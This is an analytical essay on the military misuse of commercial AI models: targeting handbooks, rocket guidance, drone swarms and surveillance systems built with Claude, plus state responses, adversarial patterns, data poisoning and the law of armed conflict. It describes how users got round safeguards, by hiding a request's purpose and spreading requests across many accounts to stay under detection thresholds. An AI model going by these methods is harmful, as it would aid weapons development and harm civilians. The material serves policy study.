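Homeland Security News Wire says that Iran has "reportedly" used commercial models to find and target US bases, but it gives no source. In the documented case, an account linked to Iran used Claude to compile "targeting handbooks" on US naval forces, according to National Herald's *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases*. The user collected ship and aircraft transponder codes, names from the captions of public military photographs, and known flaws in ships' satellite terminals. Claude also wrote scripts to search commercial satellite imagery.

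CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reports that Anthropic banned the account and told the US government. The company did not know whether Iran had used any of the material in an operation.

Iran did attack US naval forces and the naval base in Bahrain, but it had help besides any from a chatbot. The Space Review's *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury* finds that Iran chose targets in the Gulf using commercial satellite images and others that China and Russia probably supplied. MizarVision, a Chinese company, claims on its website to have quickly located US weapons across the Middle East in early 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That claim is advertising, and the company doesn't name its customers. Nobody outside Iran can say how much a chatbot contributed to the attacks.

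Most of the account's material was public, and a patient analyst could have gathered it by hand. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told CBS that it had become much harder for the US military to hide its activities. Closing one account doesn't change that. The Navy can make such material harder to gather by leaving names and places out of its photo captions.

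### What only the developer can do

A developer can refuse to serve certain users. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but CBS notes that users there can get round the block with foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks, which disguise their location. Criminals have also stolen the keys that let a company's software use an AI model. One group used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The key made the group's requests appear to come from an honest customer.

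The developer can also limit what the model will do. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests but let others through, partly because the cell hid the software's purpose. The company has since added classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers, to detect work on weapons and powerful explosives. Stricter screening also blocks more requests from legitimate engineers, because rockets and civilian drones use similar stabilization software.

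Detection depends on seeing many requests together. Suppose a weapons project needs 50 requests, each with a 4% chance of raising a warning, and the developer investigates any account that raises three. If one account sends all 50, the chance of an investigation is about 32%. If ten accounts send five each, the chance that any of them reaches three warnings is about 0.6%. A developer that links the ten accounts, for example through a shared server, can add up their warnings, which raises the chance back to about 32%.

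Real evaders use many more accounts than that. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese AI company Moonshot secretly passed its customers' questions to Claude, sending almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, so it would look like an ordinary user's.

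Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for misuse related to hacking. The bans show that its controls catch some people, but not what share, because nobody knows how many went unnoticed.

Finally, a developer can release a powerful model in stages, starting with a few trusted organisations that use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. Attackers get the same abilities later, when fewer flaws remain to exploit. The head start helps only if the organisations that run the software install the repairs in time.

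### What only the state can do

A company can name a suspect, as Anthropic did, but it sees only the activity on its own service. Intelligence agencies can compare the company's records with intercepted messages and information from human sources. They can also warn a ship's captain that an opponent is tracking the ship, which a company cannot do.

*Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, a RAND report by Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), lists the state's other means of responding to AI-enabled cyberattacks: diplomacy, law enforcement, finance, commerce, military action and intelligence. A state can impose sanctions on a hacking group's suppliers or disable its servers abroad, but a company that broke into those servers would probably be committing a crime. Prosecution works best against criminals who travel or live in cooperative countries, and it seldom reaches intelligence officers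 who stay in Beijing or Tehran.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 tries to connect the two sides. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with companies that chose to join. Its job is to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them, decide which to repair first and distribute the repairs. Without coordination, companies with powerful models might all report the same flaw and leave others unexamined.

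The clearinghouse covers flaws in conventional software. The order gives it no role in collecting adversarial patterns or prompt injections, or in passing on a developer's discovery that someone is mapping US ships. Several experts GAO consulted named poor data sharing as a main obstacle for defenders, and the clearinghouse would only partly remove that obstacle.

The order also creates a voluntary arrangement for the most capable models. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The order expressly bars using this arrangement to create a licensing requirement. It also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

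The NSA has no agreed standard to start from. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) finds no widely accepted framework for measuring these abilities and concludes that AI is likely to favour attackers in the near term. A threshold set too high would miss dangerous models, while one set too low would use up the government's 30 days on models that don't need the attention.

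Two days after the order, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that companies have a responsibility to be "careful and thoughtful" about their models' potential as weapons. According to *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026), he was concerned about what he called cyber weapons, such as Anthropic's Mythos. He has a point, since only these companies can screen users or train a model to refuse.

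But the order leaves these precautions to each company's judgement, and the Pentagon objects when a company applies its limits to the Pentagon itself. A request to model the jamming of a radar looks much the same from an American engineer as from a Chinese one. The developer therefore has to know who is asking, and the government can vouch for its own engineers more easily than the developer can identify them.

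### Where a developer's controls end

A ban stops further help from the model, but the user keeps what the model has already produced. The table lists four of the cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026.

| User | What the user built with Claude | What the user still had after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons cell in northern Yemen | Guidance software for a rocket, whose test flight apparently failed | A simulation toolkit that works offline |
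| Freelance developers in Russia | Software for a swarm of attack drones, designed to choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval | The code, some of it already loaded onto circuit boards |
| Defence researcher in China | About 16 modules for jamming radars and ranking air-defence targets, with 12 targets in Taiwan as the default scenario | The software, and a separate AI model on the researcher's own network |
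| Consultant working with Mali's intelligence service | A system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards | The whole system, which runs on local models |

The Chinese researcher and the Malian consultant could avoid a developer's controls in the easiest way, by running a model on their own machines. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back, and anyone can use the model as freely as someone who had stolen them. The developer's last chance to prevent misuse is before publication, when it decides what to train the model on and whether to publish the weights.

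The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid monitoring. Figures on banned accounts therefore probably overrepresent careless users. The effect of a ban also depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. An opponent loses a few days switching to an open model that can do the job almost as well, but the ban may end the project if only the best closed models can do it.

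### Deceiving and degrading an opponent's AI

When no company can switch off an opponent's AI, a force can attack what the AI perceives, the data it uses or the equipment it runs on. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, sorts countermeasures against perception and data by the error they are meant to cause. A force may want the system to miss something real, to detect something that isn't there, or just to make more mistakes. In his civilian example from 2019, the Chinese company Tencent hid a pattern in the picture on a roadside screen, and passing Tesla cars switched on their windscreen wipers.

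Causing any error is easier than causing a specific one, and may be enough. A commander who sees a recognition system fail unpredictably may withdraw the whole fleet, including units that work well. Forged documents, synthetic images or false sensor readings could have the same effect on a decision-support system. Cutting power, data links or undersea cables requires no knowledge of the model but is more likely to disrupt civilian life.

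*Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, argues that the United States should poison the training data of opponents' military AI before a war, as a form of covert action. A few poisoned examples might weaken many weapons at once, but the poisoner can't easily find out whether the opponent ever trained on the data.

The Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* raises the stronger objection that poisoned data rarely stays in one military system, because civilian and military users share and reuse datasets. It can reach infrastructure or humanitarian work that the poisoner never meant to affect. It could also reach the poisoner's own side if a US contractor downloaded the same public images.

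Watson (2026) writes in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* that Chinese strategists give decision-support systems a central place in what they call "intelligentized warfare". They want AI throughout command, information processing and planning, and their analyses stress combining data from many sources. A force organised this way would have good reason to protect its own data and attack an opponent's. Kwik counts China among the militaries that regard countermeasures against AI as a major concern, but his source is a paper from a US Air Force institute that studies China.

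The misuse cases add some detail about practice. One Chinese user asked Claude about a vehicle-mounted microwave weapon built to stop drone swarms, and wanted to find its supplier and develop countermeasures. In the Russian cases, the theft of the drone vision kit shows that Russian intelligence wants to know how the vision systems on Ukraine's drones work, and the freelance team trained its own classifier on Ukrainian combat footage. Both are also evidence of practice, and neither establishes Russia's doctrine on deceiving an opponent's AI.

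### Why a method loses value once the opponent knows it

This kind of countermeasure exploits a particular weakness, which an opponent can repair after learning of it. RAND estimated that developing a fix would take days to weeks. A single captured vehicle would give the opponent the pattern to retrain on. A net or a smokescreen keeps more of its value after capture because it physically blocks the view.

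This gives a force a reason to save its best method for an important day, but waiting has a cost too. Suppose a pattern works today, and each month there is a 15% chance that the opponent replaces its model for unrelated reasons. The chance that the pattern still works after six months is

0.85⁶ ≈ 38%

Using the pattern in a minor raid would reveal it, but if the force held it back for six months, it would more likely than not be useless. The force may not find out whether the pattern still works until the day it needs it.

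Keeping an attack secret also conflicts with defence. If both sides build on the same openly published model, a pattern that fools the opponent's drones may fool the force's own. Telling the developer would lead to a repair, but a published repair would also protect the opponent. The force could instead retrain its own copy in secret. That would leave allies and civilian users of the model exposed, so someone senior enough to weigh their interests should decide.

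### When a countermeasure makes a weapon strike civilians

The law of armed conflict generally allows deception, such as camouflage, decoys and false signals. If a decoy draws a bomb onto the wrong building, the law still attributes the attack to the side that dropped the bomb. Kwik, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, asks whether this attribution should also hold when one side deliberately makes the other's AI misidentify people.

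The answer determines which side has the heavier duties to protect civilians. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States has signed but not ratified, the attacker must check that a target is lawful, take feasible steps to reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A party that isn't attacking has lighter duties, such as taking constant care to spare civilians, and doesn't have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, so if each side believes the other is the attacker, neither will do so.

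A printed pattern is not violent in itself. Lawyers faced the same problem with cyberattacks, and many now treat an act as an attack if the person responsible intends or can foresee violent effects. Kwik applies this to AI, arguing that the person responsible for a countermeasure becomes the attacker if he or she intends or foresees that it will cause death, injury or damage.

| Aim of the countermeasure | Is its author the attacker? |
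|---|---|
| Make the weapon fire on its owner's forces | Yes, and the author must weigh the risk to civilians nearby |
| Make the weapon fire on civilians | Yes, and the attack is unlawful |
| Make the weapon waste its fire on anything else | Yes, if the author can foresee that shots will hit people or property |
| Make the weapon less accurate in general | Depends on how clearly the author can foresee violence |
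| Hide people or vehicles from the weapon | Disputed, since the weapon becomes less violent, but some would count serious harm to military capacity |

One of Kwik's examples, with some details added, shows how the test works. An automatic gun turret guards a base near a village and fires at people whom its software labels as armed. At the village market, insurgents hand out shopping bags printed with a pattern that the software mistakes for a rifle.

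1. Suppose the insurgents want the turret to kill villagers and turn the population against the base. They are attacking civilians through the turret, which may be a war crime.
2. Suppose they only want the turret to waste ammunition, but they know that villagers walk past it with their shopping. They can foresee deaths, so they are the attackers. Nearly everyone hit would be a civilian, so they can't lawfully go ahead.
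3. Suppose that a year earlier they had poisoned some public images to make recognition software in general more likely to see rifles. They couldn't know who would use the images, or where. The harm is too remote for the test, and the turret's owner remains the attacker, though the insurgents may have failed to take constant care.

In all three cases, the owner must check that the turret works reliably, monitor it and switch it off once it begins to misfire. Kwik limits these duties to countermeasures that the owner could foresee and identify. An owner could hardly claim that a pattern was unforeseeable if researchers had published it years before.

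In his second case, Kwik departs from the *Oslo Manual*, a 2020 guide by legal experts. Under the manual, someone who takes control of a weapon takes on responsibility for its use, as does someone who deliberately makes it fire indiscriminately. Someone who foresees that result but does not intend it may breach lesser duties, but the weapon's owner remains the attacker. Kwik goes further because even a careful owner may be unable to detect a hidden pattern before the weapon fires.

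Hiding from a weapon can also raise the question of perfidy, which includes gaining protection by pretending to be a civilian or a Red Cross worker. Paint that makes a classifier label a launcher "other" resembles ordinary camouflage, but a pattern that makes it label the launcher "ambulance" is harder to judge. Kwik leans towards the view that only a person can be deceived in the legal sense, so fooling software alone wouldn't be perfidy. The case for perfidy is stronger if an operator reads the label and cancels a strike because of it.

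### Objections to the test

William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, compares some countermeasures to a fencer's parry. A defender who deflects a blow hasn't chosen a new victim or used the weapon as their own, so Boothby would leave responsibility with the attacker. This view has some force when soldiers have seconds to stop an incoming drone and can't calculate where it will land. It is less persuasive for the bags, which the insurgents planned, printed and handed out among people they knew would be at risk.

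Boothby and Kwik both admit that proof is another difficulty, because a court can't see what the insurgents knew. Kwik suggests inferring it from the design, since someone who triggers a backdoor at a chosen moment almost certainly wanted the result. But the logs and the model belong to the turret's owner, who would prefer the blame to fall on the insurgents, so outside investigators would need access to both. Kwik replies that his test is mainly for people who want to obey the law and need to know their duties beforehand.

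A test based on foresight may also reward ignorance, because a group that never checks what its pattern does can claim that it foresaw no harm. Courts could ask what a reasonable person in the group's position would have expected, but Kwik accepts that lawyers have long disagreed about how certain a harm must be to count as foreseeable. His proposal is one scholar's reading of general rules, and no treaty deals specifically with countermeasures against AI.

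The test is weakest for data poisoned long before a war. The longer the gap between the poisoning and the harm, the less the poisoner can foresee and the less likely the poisoning is to count as an attack. But a longer gap also gives the data more time to spread into civilian systems. A government that secretly poisoned public images today might therefore never have to weigh the civilian harm as an attacker would, even if the poisoned images caused a hospital's software to fail years later.
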